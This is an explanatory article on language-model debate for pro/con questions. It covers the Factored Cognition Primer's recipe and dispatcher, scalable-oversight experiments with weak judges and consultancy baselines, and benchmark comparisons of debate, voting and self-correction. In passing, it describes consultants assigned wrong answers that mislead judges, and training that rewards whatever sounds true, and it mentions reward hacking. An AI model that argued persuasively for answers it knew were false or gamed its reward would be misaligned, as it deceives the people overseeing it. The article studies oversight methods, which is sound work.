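# Debate between language models as a way to answer pro/con questions

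## What does it mean to answer a question by debate?

A pro/con question, such as "Should we legalize all drugs?", has two opposed answers, each with real arguments behind it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer such a question directly or by debate. In a debate, two copies of the model (the debaters) take turns arguing opposite sides, and a person or another model (the judge) reads the exchange and decides.

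Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to check alone, and they hoped that an opponent would make it difficult for a debater to get away with a false claim. Researchers have since used debate for other purposes, and the word now covers set-ups that have rather little in common. A small program from 2022 shows the basic parts.

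### The Primer's debate recipe

The program comes from the *Factored Cognition Primer* by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), an online tutorial on writing recipes, which are short programs that answer a question by combining several calls to a language model. The debate recipe's default question is the one about drugs. The recipe usually used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The recipe stores a debate as a list of turns, each pairing a speaker's name with a message. Before it calls any model, the program adds the question to the list, then "I'm in favor." from Alice and "I'm against." from Bob. Only these scripted lines assign the debaters their sides. They also restrict the recipe to questions that a person can be for or against. For example, "I'm in favor" doesn't answer "Where should I go on vacation?", a question from the 2018 paper.

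To get the next message, the program turns the list into a transcript with one line per turn, in which the debater whose turn it is appears as "You". In Alice's prompt (the text that the model receives), for example, her earlier lines are labeled "You" and Bob's are labeled "Bob". A short instruction above the transcript gives the debater's name and the number of turns left, and includes the sentence "You are trying to win the debate using reason and evidence." It also forbids repetition and allows one or two sentences per turn. The prompt ends with the word "You", a colon and an opening quotation mark, so that the natural continuation is the debater's next line. The program keeps what the model writes up to the first line break, adds it to the list and moves on to the other debater.

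After their scripted openings, Alice and Bob exchange eight messages, four each, and Bob always has the last word.

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, are one model reading the same list, with a different name replaced for each debater. The code creates two agents, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that this makes no difference, since the agents carry nothing over from one call to the next. Any disagreement in the transcript comes from the prompt.

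In the tutorial's sample debate, Alice begins by calling the war on drugs a failure, and Bob answers that legalization would increase drug use and addiction. Alice cites Portugal, where drug use among young people supposedly fell after legalization. Bob replies that even if fewer people used drugs, there would be more addicts, and so more crime. They then argue about whether addicts would get better access to treatment and who would pay for it. Bob closes by saying that legalization would create a lot of new problems, but he doesn't name any.

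Alice is wrong that all drugs have been "legal since 2001" in Portugal. In July 2001, Portugal decriminalized personal use and the possession of up to ten days' supply, according to the US Office of National Drug Control Policy's *Drug Decriminalization in Portugal*. Trafficking and cultivation remained crimes. The EU drugs agency's country report (EMCDDA, 2019) likewise describes a law that covers only personal consumption. Bob could easily have replied that a country that still prosecutes dealers is weak evidence about legalizing everything, but did not. GPT-3 is a very old model by now, and a debater from 2026 would probably catch the error. Still, when one model plays both parts, an error it picked up in training can appear in Alice's argument and go unnoticed in Bob's, and the recipe has no search step or source text that might expose it.

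When the eight turns are over, the program returns the transcript and stops. There is no verdict. Strictly speaking the recipe doesn't answer the question at all; it leaves that to whoever reads the output. Stuhlmüller and colleagues set the judge as an exercise for the reader. A further exercise is to collect a model's judgments twice, once from the question alone and once after the debate, and to look for systematic differences. That is a small version of the experiment that much of the later research runs. (Making debate one of several actions that a system can pick for a given question is another exercise.)

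Staff at Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, wrote the tutorial. Ought's aim, as quoted by its funder Open Philanthropy, was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Most of its staff later moved to Elicit, a company it spun off (Ought 2023). The recipe credits the 2018 paper, and both projects drew on Paul Christiano's search for ways to break hard questions into easier ones. Ought pursued this idea under the name "factored cognition", and Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

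The Primer's recipe leaves out a large part of the 2018 proposal, in which debate is a training method. The debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, which serve as their reward. After training, nobody needs to run the debate any more, because a debater's opening answer should be good enough to use. The Primer instead takes a model that hasn't been trained to debate and runs the debate without using it for training. Researchers have since done the training too, including Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but running the Primer's code brings none of its benefits or side effects.

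### Disputed facts, disputed values and policies

What counts as a good debate depends on the kind of question. Textbooks on argument distinguish claims of fact, value and policy, and a good answer looks different for each.

A claim of fact says that something is or is not so. *Propositions of Fact, Value & Policy*, a student handout from San José State University, gives the example that converting to solar energy can save homeowners money. People may disagree about this, but it has an answer, and evidence can often settle it. A debate over a disputed fact succeeds if the judge reaches the true answer. Researchers can score that only if they know the answer themselves, so the best-known experiments on debate use questions with an answer key. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that such results may not extend to questions where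 the answer is "very gray".

"It is wrong to avoid jury duty" is one of the handout's claims of value. No observation would settle it, and two people who agree on every fact about juries can still disagree about it, so it is unclear what it would mean for a debate on such a claim to be accurate. A reader can fairly ask only that the debate present each side's best case and show which commitments lead to which verdict.

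Policy questions are about whether to do something, and they combine questions of fact and value. LibreTexts' *Proposition of Policy* illustrates this with the claim that lawmakers should reconsider the legal status of marijuana. This claim depends on a claim of fact, that smoking marijuana does less harm than smoking cigarettes, and a claim of value, that the prejudices behind the current law are outdated. According to Macmillan's *Claims of Policy*, another textbook page, people making a policy argument usually define the problem, explain why it is a problem, and only then propose the change.

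The Primer gives "Should marijuana be legalized?" as an example of a question suited to debate. A "yes" can fail because the judge has the facts wrong, or because the judge has every fact right but weighs personal freedom against public health differently from the person who asked. A good answer to a policy question separates the facts from the weighing, so that the person asking can accept the facts and redo the weighing. The Primer's other example, "Is veganism better for the environment?", is mostly a question of fact, but somebody still has to decide how much land use matters relative to emissions before "better" has a definite meaning.

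Nearly everything Alice and Bob say about drugs is a prediction about use, addiction, crime or the cost of treatment. Neither asks whether adults should be free to take drugs, or whether the state should protect people from themselves, though for many readers that is the main issue. Perhaps the instruction to win by "reason and evidence" leads the model to favor predictions, but one sample debate is too little to tell.

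### Debate before a judge and debate among peers

Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a paper on how multi-agent debate fails, notes that both are called "multi-agent debate".

Judge-mediated debate is the older form. In Irving and colleagues' game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads everything and picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge is part of the game's definition, and the interesting case is a judge who knows less than the debaters. The Primer's recipe is the same game without the judge's decision.

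Most experiments also assign each debater an answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave two models opposite answers to defend, usually over three rounds, and then showed the transcript to a judge model that was in most cases weaker. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters and human judges. The judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate began and revised it as the debate went on, so we can see how the arguments changed their estimates.

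In peer debate, models revise their answers after reading each other's, without a separate judge or assigned sides. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers and updated its own, and this repeated for a set number of rounds. In one example, two copies counted the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 595, which is correct, and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy changed its answer to 560, which was still wrong, and then to 595 a round later. If the copies keep disagreeing, a vote can decide the answer.

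In peer debate, models check each other's answers and revise their own. In the 2018 game, each debater defends one answer before a judge, and changing it means losing. If Alice has answered the vacation question with Alaska and Bob has answered with Bali, Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

For this reason, a result about one procedure does not carry over to the other. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) put 50 opinion questions to committees of two or three models and compared each member's first choice with its last. In every configuration, the choice stayed the same in more than 90 percent of comparisons. This suggests that models rarely persuade each other to switch sides on such questions. But it is not evidence against judge-mediated debate, where the judge needs advocates who hold their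 positions and the open question is whether the judge's view changes. Positive results do not carry over either. The copies in Du and colleagues' experiments almost always converged on one answer, usually a more accurate one, but nobody had to choose between two well-argued cases, so the experiments do not show whether a less able reader could choose correctly.

A label such as "adversarial debate" is a poor guide to which procedure a paper tested. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent methods, divides them into collaborative debate, which seeks consensus, and adversarial debate, which is meant to prevent groupthink. In both cases it tests whether the group answers more reliably than a single model. It is safer to check who makes the final decision, and whether the researchers measured the quality of the group's answer or the accuracy of a judge who needed help.

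### What researchers compare debate with

To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers need a comparison without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also double the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy can hold as much text as a round of debate.

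The adviser in a consultancy is wrong half of the time by design. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy represents the worst outcome of such training. It also resembles an ordinary use of chatbots. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person who questions one model about its answer and then decides whether to accept it is in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

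Consultancy may be too easy to beat, however, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede about their own results. They therefore also looked at open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would choose itself. Their consultant chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task, so it misleads the judge far less often than a consultant that is assigned its answer.

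In the simplest comparison, the direct answer, the judge reads the question and answers it without a debate or an adviser. This is a harder test for debate than consultancy is, because a lone consultant who argues for the wrong answer can leave the judge worse off than having no help. If debate beats consultancy but only matches the direct answer, the second advocate may only have undone the harm done by the first.

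## When should a system choose debate over another way of answering?

The Primer's debate recipe calls the model eight times, while a direct answer takes one. For most questions the extra calls would be wasted, so a system that can run debates also needs a way to decide which questions to debate.

Ought's *Action Selection*, the Primer's chapter on this problem, lists seven "actions" a model can take to answer a question. It can answer directly, run a debate "if it's a pro/con question", search a long text, break the question into subquestions, search the web with Google, run a computation in Python, or write out reasoning steps. Debate is the only action listed with a condition, which is that the question has two sides. In most later research, the choice depends instead on whether the model's first answer looks doubtful, which can pick out quite different questions.

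### The Primer's dispatcher

The dispatcher, which picks the action, is another call to the language model. Stuhlmüller and colleagues build it with only three of the seven actions: web search, computation and reasoning. Each action has a name, a description of when it helps, and a recipe that carries it out. Web search, for example, is for "obscure facts or current information", and reasoning is for logical deduction or "evidence-based reasoning". The program puts the question and the three numbered descriptions into a prompt, with an instruction to choose the option that will most help the model "give an accurate answer". The prompt ends with "I want to use option #", and the program runs the recipe for whichever number the model rates most likely to come next.

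The Primer gives these probabilities for four questions, and answers for three of them:

| Question | Web search | Computation | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people live in Germany? | 0.989 | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 84,370,487, as of September 12, 2022 |
| What is sqrt(2^8)? | 0.000005 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 16.0 |
| Is transhumanism desirable? | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Each individual must decide |
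| What are the effects of climate change? | 0.77 | 0.008 | 0.22 | None given |

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The dispatcher gave a probability of 0.993 that this was a question for reasoning, which was the right choice among its three options. But that probability doesn't measure how good the answer will be.

The answer about transhumanism is empty. In the reasoning recipe, the first call writes out reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step", and the second turns that reasoning into a short answer. If the first call produced any reasons for or against transhumanism, the short answer omits them. Stuhlmüller and colleagues call the three results "arguably better answers than we'd get without augmentation". That is plausible for Germany and the square root, but hard to believe for transhumanism. People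 who ask whether it is desirable already know that they can make up their own minds, and presumably want some help doing so. A debate would at least give them arguments to weigh. Alice might argue that longer, healthier lives are worth having, and Bob that only the rich would get them.

### Adding debate to the list

In the Primer's exercise on adding debate as an action, Stuhlmüller and colleagues provide a description that recommends debate for pro/con questions with "different perspectives, arguments, and evidence". The transhumanism question fits that description well, so the dispatcher would probably choose debate for it, though the Primer doesn't show a run.

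The new action can't run yet because its entry has a name and a description but no recipe. The code requires a recipe for every action, so Python would stop with an error before the dispatcher received a question. Adding the existing debate recipe would fix the error, because it takes a question and returns text, as the other actions do. But that text is a transcript, so someone who asked whether transhumanism is desirable would get ten lines of debate between Alice and Bob.

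The programmer still has to write a judge and decide whether it returns a verdict, a probability, or perhaps each side's best case. The dispatcher's prompt may also need to change, because the dispatcher has to choose the action that leads to the most accurate answer, and it isn't clear what an accurate answer about transhumanism would be.

### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

Later researchers considered the same choice as a way to cut costs. They mostly use questions with an answer key, and they want to run a debate only when it will correct a wrong answer.

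Debate improves on a single answer in a minority of cases. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) compared single answers with three-agent debates on six benchmarks. On medical exam questions, debate corrected a wrong answer in 11.9 percent of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6.6 percent. On the remaining four-fifths of the questions, it didn't change whether the answer was right, and it used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single answer. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested debate in a system that classifies how arguments relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. The gains came where the system's first prediction was uncertain. Where it was confident, 62 percent of the changes were for the worse.

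A system could save money, and perhaps avoid some errors, by debating only when there is reason to doubt its first answer. Researchers have tried several signals for deciding when to debate.

The simplest is the model's own confidence. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, have one model answer first. For an answer of n tokens, the confidence score is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

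c = (P(t₁) + P(t₂) + … + P(tₙ)) / n

If the first agent's confidence score is above a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, its answer stands. Otherwise two more agents answer the question, all three read each other's answers and confidence scores, and each revises once. A vote or a judge then settles the final answer. A question answered without debate takes one model call, and a debate settled by vote takes six.

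Fan and colleagues object that wrong answers often get high confidence scores too, and that choosing the threshold takes labeled examples from the test itself. In their system, iMAD, the model answers, argues for a plausible alternative, and rates its confidence in both. A program then extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words and readability scores, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether to debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets they did not use for testing.

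Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, used disagreement to decide when to debate. They sampled three answers from the same model and computed the entropy of the votes, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is 0 bits if all three answers agree, about 0.92 if two agree, and about 1.58 if all three differ. They triggered a debate when entropy was above 1, which happens only when all three answers differ, and otherwise kept the majority answer. They allowed every method at most 960 generated tokens per question, but actual use differed. On one benchmark the median debate produced 518 tokens, compared with 26 for three votes.

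Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, look for the weakest point in the final answer, because average confidence can hide one doubtful word in a long, confident explanation. Their system, LASE, starts with one "leader" model. It consults other agents if any token in the leader's answer has too low a probability, or if the leader's probabilities at any token are too spread out. One agent attacks the answer and the leader revises it. If the revised answer still fails this confidence test, a second agent offers support, and after that the system can consult an "expert". LASE stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the test.

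The table gives one result from each study, with the cost in brackets. Costs are per question, except those from Hu and colleagues, which are per 10,000 questions.

| Study | Model and test | Single answer | Always debate | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, reasoning about stories | 55.8% (1 call) | 57.3% (6 calls) | 57.1% (1.8 calls) |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, medical exams | 76.6% (653 tokens) | 81.9% (4,034 tokens) | 82.0% (1,300 tokens) |
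| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step questions | 39.7% (4.42 dollars) | 43.7% (31.94 dollars) | 45.0% (16.19 dollars) |
| Yoa and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 80.0% (700 tokens) | 74.8% (11,800 tokens) | 87.2% (1,100 tokens) |

Selective debate matches or beats constant debate in every row, to within a fraction of a point, and uses far fewer model calls. It is less clear that the debates themselves improved the scores. When Eo and colleagues ran the story test with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, their system averaged 1.02 calls per question. Since each debate takes six calls, it debated only three or four of the 756 questions, yet it got about eleven more right than the single-model baseline. Most of that gain must have another source, perhaps a difference in the prompts. In another of their tests, on 229 questions, a small model scored 70.74 percent whether it always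 debated or never did. Selective debate got one more answer right, for a score of 71.18 percent.

Hu and colleagues found that Llama would score 56 percent on their multi-step questions instead of 45 if a system could always tell in advance whether voting or debate would give the right answer. The entropy rule achieved about a ninth of the possible gain over always debating, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

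Their breakdown shows why. Debate corrected a wrong majority answer on 47 of the 300 questions. The rule caught the 16 where all three votes had differed, but missed the 14 where two votes had agreed and the 17 where the vote had been unanimous. It did find questions where debate was unlikely to do harm, which is what the title means by "debate-safe". When all three votes differed, debate replaced a right answer with a wrong one on only 2 of 74 questions. Part of the reason is that the vote was right on only 16 percent of those questions, so debate had few right answers to change.

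They also asked the model for one reason why each of the 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, and then whether to change or keep the answer. The model changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. It may have just followed the wording of the prompt, but either way the test was no use for separating right answers from wrong ones.

A second model may catch confident errors better than repeated sampling from one model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the answers on which a single model's own samples showed the least uncertainty. Other models disagreed more with the wrong answers in this group than with the right ones.

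Yoa and colleagues also derive a formula for the benefit of selective debate. Let u be the share of questions that the system flags as uncertain, ρ the chance that a consulted agent brings a correct answer, and δ the amount by which seeing that answer raises the leader's chance of being right. Accuracy rises by at least u × ρ × δ. If the system flags a fifth of questions, a consulted agent brings a correct answer half the time, and seeing it raises the leader's chance of being right by 30 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting others does no harm on average when none of them has the right answer, which is generous given how often debates in the other studies turned right answers into wrong ones.

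The models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models get more of these questions right on the first attempt, which leaves fewer errors for a debate to correct.

### Can doubt about an answer reveal a pro/con question?

All of these systems look for answers that are probably wrong. "Is transhumanism desirable?" has no answer key, so ρ and δ have no meaning for it. It is worth debating because thoughtful people disagree about it, and a model can have learned about that disagreement and still give a confident, one-sided answer.

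Hu and colleagues' rule sends a question to debate only when three votes all differ. This can't happen with a yes/no question, which has only two answers, so the rule would never send one to debate unless "it depends" counts as a third answer.

Confidence scores are not much more promising. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including 100 topics from procon.org. In an early test, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. A model will look certain if it picks the same side every time in much the same words, or if it consistently replies that everyone must decide for themselves. The Primer's answer about transhumanism might well have passed every confidence test above.

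Consulting other models may not help either, because they tend to make the same argument. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave five leading models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a question is settled.

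*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that standard uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether uncertainty measures could pick out contested questions in a set of yes/no questions from fact-checking sources. The contested questions had conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" None of the six measures was useful for detecting them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, scored 0.50, and the other five measures scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The test used only 100 questions and, for these figures, one small model, so the differences between measures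 mean little.

The self-critique in iMAD is the most promising of these signals for pro/con questions, because the model has to write out the opposing case. If both cases are about equally strong, that is a reason to debate. However, Fan and colleagues trained their network on questions with right and wrong answers and tested it only on such questions.

Even the rules for ending a debate can be wrong for pro/con questions, where debaters are supposed to defend opposing answers. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), if the two debating models stick to different answers, the system treats this as a deadlock and escalates to a further stage.

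Classifying the question, as the Primer's dispatcher does, therefore seems better than measuring doubt about the answer. A model can have high confidence in an answer about marijuana and still classify the question as one people argue about. The dispatcher can still make mistakes. It could treat "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" as a question to search for, and the Primer's four examples are too few to estimate an error rate. A sensible design might classify the question first and use confidence only for questions that have a right answer.

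### Search first, debate second

The Primer's dispatcher picks a single action. For the question about climate change, it gave web search 0.77 and reasoning 0.22, which suggests that both would be useful, but the program would run only the search. Ought's *Iterative action selection* gives a clearer example of a question that needs more than one action. It asks for the logarithm of the number of people living in the US and China, so a system has to look up the populations before it can compute the answer. Ought never wrote the chapter's planned explanation of how to choose a sequence of actions and left the problem as an exercise.

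Many pro/con questions also need a search before the debate. To debate whether veganism is better for the environment, Alice and Bob need figures on the land use and emissions of different diets. Without a search, they rely on what the model learned in training, which is how the error about Portugal went uncorrected. If the system searches first and gives both debaters the same sources, each can check the other's claims, and they can use their turns to argue about what the figures imply. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters can quote and link to reference sources, and the judge's instructions include checking whether specific evidence supports each claim.

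Searching first can also make the debate unnecessary. If the question turns out to depend on one well-documented fact, the system can report that fact.

A single search for "Is veganism better for the environment?" may return results that mostly favor one side, leaving one debater with little evidence. Separate searches for each side would reduce this problem. It also helps if the system can search again during the debate, because a debater may bring up something the first search didn't cover, such as the water that almond orchards use. For transhumanism, a search could turn up evidence on what enhancement technologies can do and what they cost, but Alice and Bob would still have to argue about whether people should want them.

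## What does debate add to one model's reasoning or to a majority vote?

A dispatcher that recognizes "Should marijuana be legalized?" as a pro/con question would send it to debate. But one model could also answer it alone, as could several copies of a model that never read each other's answers. These methods are simpler and usually take less compute, so debate is worth using only if it adds something they lack.

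### Five ways to answer one question

Asked directly, a model might reply that marijuana should be legal for adults, with a sentence or two of explanation. With a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It might discuss arrests, tax revenue and the risk to teenagers, which gives the reader something to check. But each step builds on the earlier ones, so if the second sentence favors legalization, the rest can easily become a case for legalization with a line about risks at the end.

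In self-correction, a model revises its own answer. The revision might add a missing point, such as drugged driving, or it might only refine the points already there. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists "degeneration-of-thought" among the weaknesses that led researchers to try peer debate. This means that once a model becomes confident in an answer, reflecting on it stops producing new ideas.

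A majority vote collects several answers from the same model and returns the most common one. If eight out of ten answers favor legalization, the tally shows how often the model leans that way. It doesn't mean there is an 80 percent probability that legalization is right, and it includes no reasons. A program could print all ten explanations, but the eight in favor wouldn't address the arguments in the other two.

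In a peer debate, each copy reads the others' answers before it revises its own. How much the copies seem to disagree depends heavily on the prompt. In Qian's opinion debates, each turn included an instruction to seek common ground, stay neutral or stress-test the other positions. When told to seek common ground, models reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the models. When told to stress-test, they did so in 10 to 19 percent. Yet the models rarely changed their chosen option. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less sure of its reasons. After an objection, its most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. So a fierce exchange about marijuana may result more from the prompt's instruction than from real doubt, though it can still raise objections that a vote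 would leave out.

To compare the accuracy of these methods, researchers again use questions with an answer key.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

A peer debate usually ends in a vote, so it could improve on a single answer both by collecting several answers and by letting the models discuss them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the two effects separately. It had five copies of a model answer each question independently, then compared a vote on those answers with the vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion.

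Voting can help a good deal without any discussion. Take a yes/no question and three independent answers, each with a 60 percent chance of being right:

- All three are right: 0.6³ = 0.216
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432

If each answer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority of three answers is right 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five is right 68.3 percent of the time. Voting makes a model that is usually wrong less accurate. If each answer has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time.

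Answers from one model aren't really independent, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for how much this matters. If N answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. The formula is for averaging numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes, but it explains why a tenth copy of the same model may add very little.

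Even so, voting did better than debate in Choi and colleagues' main experiment. On seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0 percent with a single answer, 72.4 percent with a vote, and 69.9 percent in the best of nine debate set-ups, which differed in the number of rounds and in who read whose answers. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1 percent with a single answer, 76.9 percent with a vote, and 73.8 percent in its best debate. Six of the nine set-ups left Qwen worse off than answering once, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single model.

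Debate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic. A vote among the five Qwen copies was right 99 percent of the time before debate and 76 percent after two rounds of all-to-all debate, while one copy alone averaged 81 percent. A vote can only remove errors that differ from copy to copy, so it doesn't help when the copies have picked up an error from each other.

Debate beat a majority vote on some tests. On commonsense questions, Qwen scored up to 85.7 percent after debate and 83.0 percent with a vote. On medical questions, when the copies played roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2 percent and the vote 82.4 percent. These gains are small, and choosing the best of several debate set-ups slightly favors debate in the comparison.

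### Discussion as a martingale

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why discussion adds so little. They model a copy's chance of giving the right answer as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the standard example. In this model, discussion can raise or lower a copy's chance of being right, but on average it leaves that chance unchanged.

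In their model, each copy holds a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its count. Suppose three copies each start with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so that each is right 60 percent of the time. In a round of debate, every copy reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. The total goes from 10 to 13:

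| Right answers among the three | Chance of this happening | Each copy's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Each copy moves toward the right answer 64.8 percent of the time, but the moves in the wrong direction are larger, so the average over all four rows is still exactly 60 percent. A second vote would be right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly less than the 64.8 percent before the discussion, because every copy has now taken the same three answers into account.

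The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition. For different models, Choi and colleagues show instead that a group-level measure stays constant in expectation.

The model leaves out the reasons that the copies give, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one count. People run debates because they hope that good reasons will count for more. The theorem assumes that they don't and works out what follows, so it can't show whether they do. The experiments are more important evidence, because the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as it would if the copies were mostly counting answers.

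Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if right answers counted for more by locking a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3 percent, compared with 50.0 percent in ordinary debate. This method requires an answer key. A practical substitute was to let a copy keep its answer if it matched the majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still a little below a plain vote.

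### Self-correction often does as well for less

Like voting, having a model revise its own answer takes less compute than debate. A debate gives each model a second and third look at the question, which might help even if the model reads nobody else's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of a model over three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened explanations before revising. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy read explanations that other copies had written for unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote among the ten copies, so the comparison isolates the effect of what they read while revising.

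The table shows the percentage of correct answers on hard school mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated explanations | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
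| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, mostly because each copy had to read so much. The first two columns show Qwen's accuracy in mathematics more than doubling with debate, but that gain doesn't depend on debate, since revising alone and voting does slightly better.

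Relevant arguments gave Qwen no measurable advantage over irrelevant ones. Strangely, explanations of unrelated problems helped it more than explanations of the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the copies may have picked up useful bits of arithmetic from the unrelated explanations.

The models failed in different ways. In mathematics, a Ministral copy that had the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading its peers' responses, and a copy with a wrong answer corrected it only 11 percent of the time. Qwen's copies gave up a right answer only 7 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 19 percent of the time, yet debate still did worse than self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen's copies adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5 percent of the time.

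Another measure is how often at least one copy had the right answer but the team still got it wrong. For Ministral in mathematics, at least one copy was right on 53.0 percent of problems, but the team was right on only 20.7 percent. That is a real loss, because ten copies are unlikely to guess a long number. The measure is less convincing on multiple-choice questions, since ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94 percent of the time. It would mean almost nothing on a yes/no question, because at least one copy is right whenever the copies disagree.

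*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate on yes/no verdicts, which at least look like answers to a pro/con question. Small models judged whether a student model's solution to a problem was correct. In a debate, three models gave independent verdicts, then criticized and refined them for up to five rounds. The most accurate debate, among copies of Qwen3 4B, was right 87.04 percent of the time, compared with 87.81 percent for the same model alone. The best debate between different models scored 84.52 percent, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Voting barely helped, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three scored 89.61 percent, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

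Laddha and colleagues think that a binary verdict gives the models little to exchange, so a model that was right can switch to another model's confident but wrong verdict. That may be true of their task, in which every judge was given the correct answer and mainly had to compare against it. A question about marijuana also has a yes-or-no answer, but it gives the models far more to argue about, so I wouldn't infer much from these figures about such questions.

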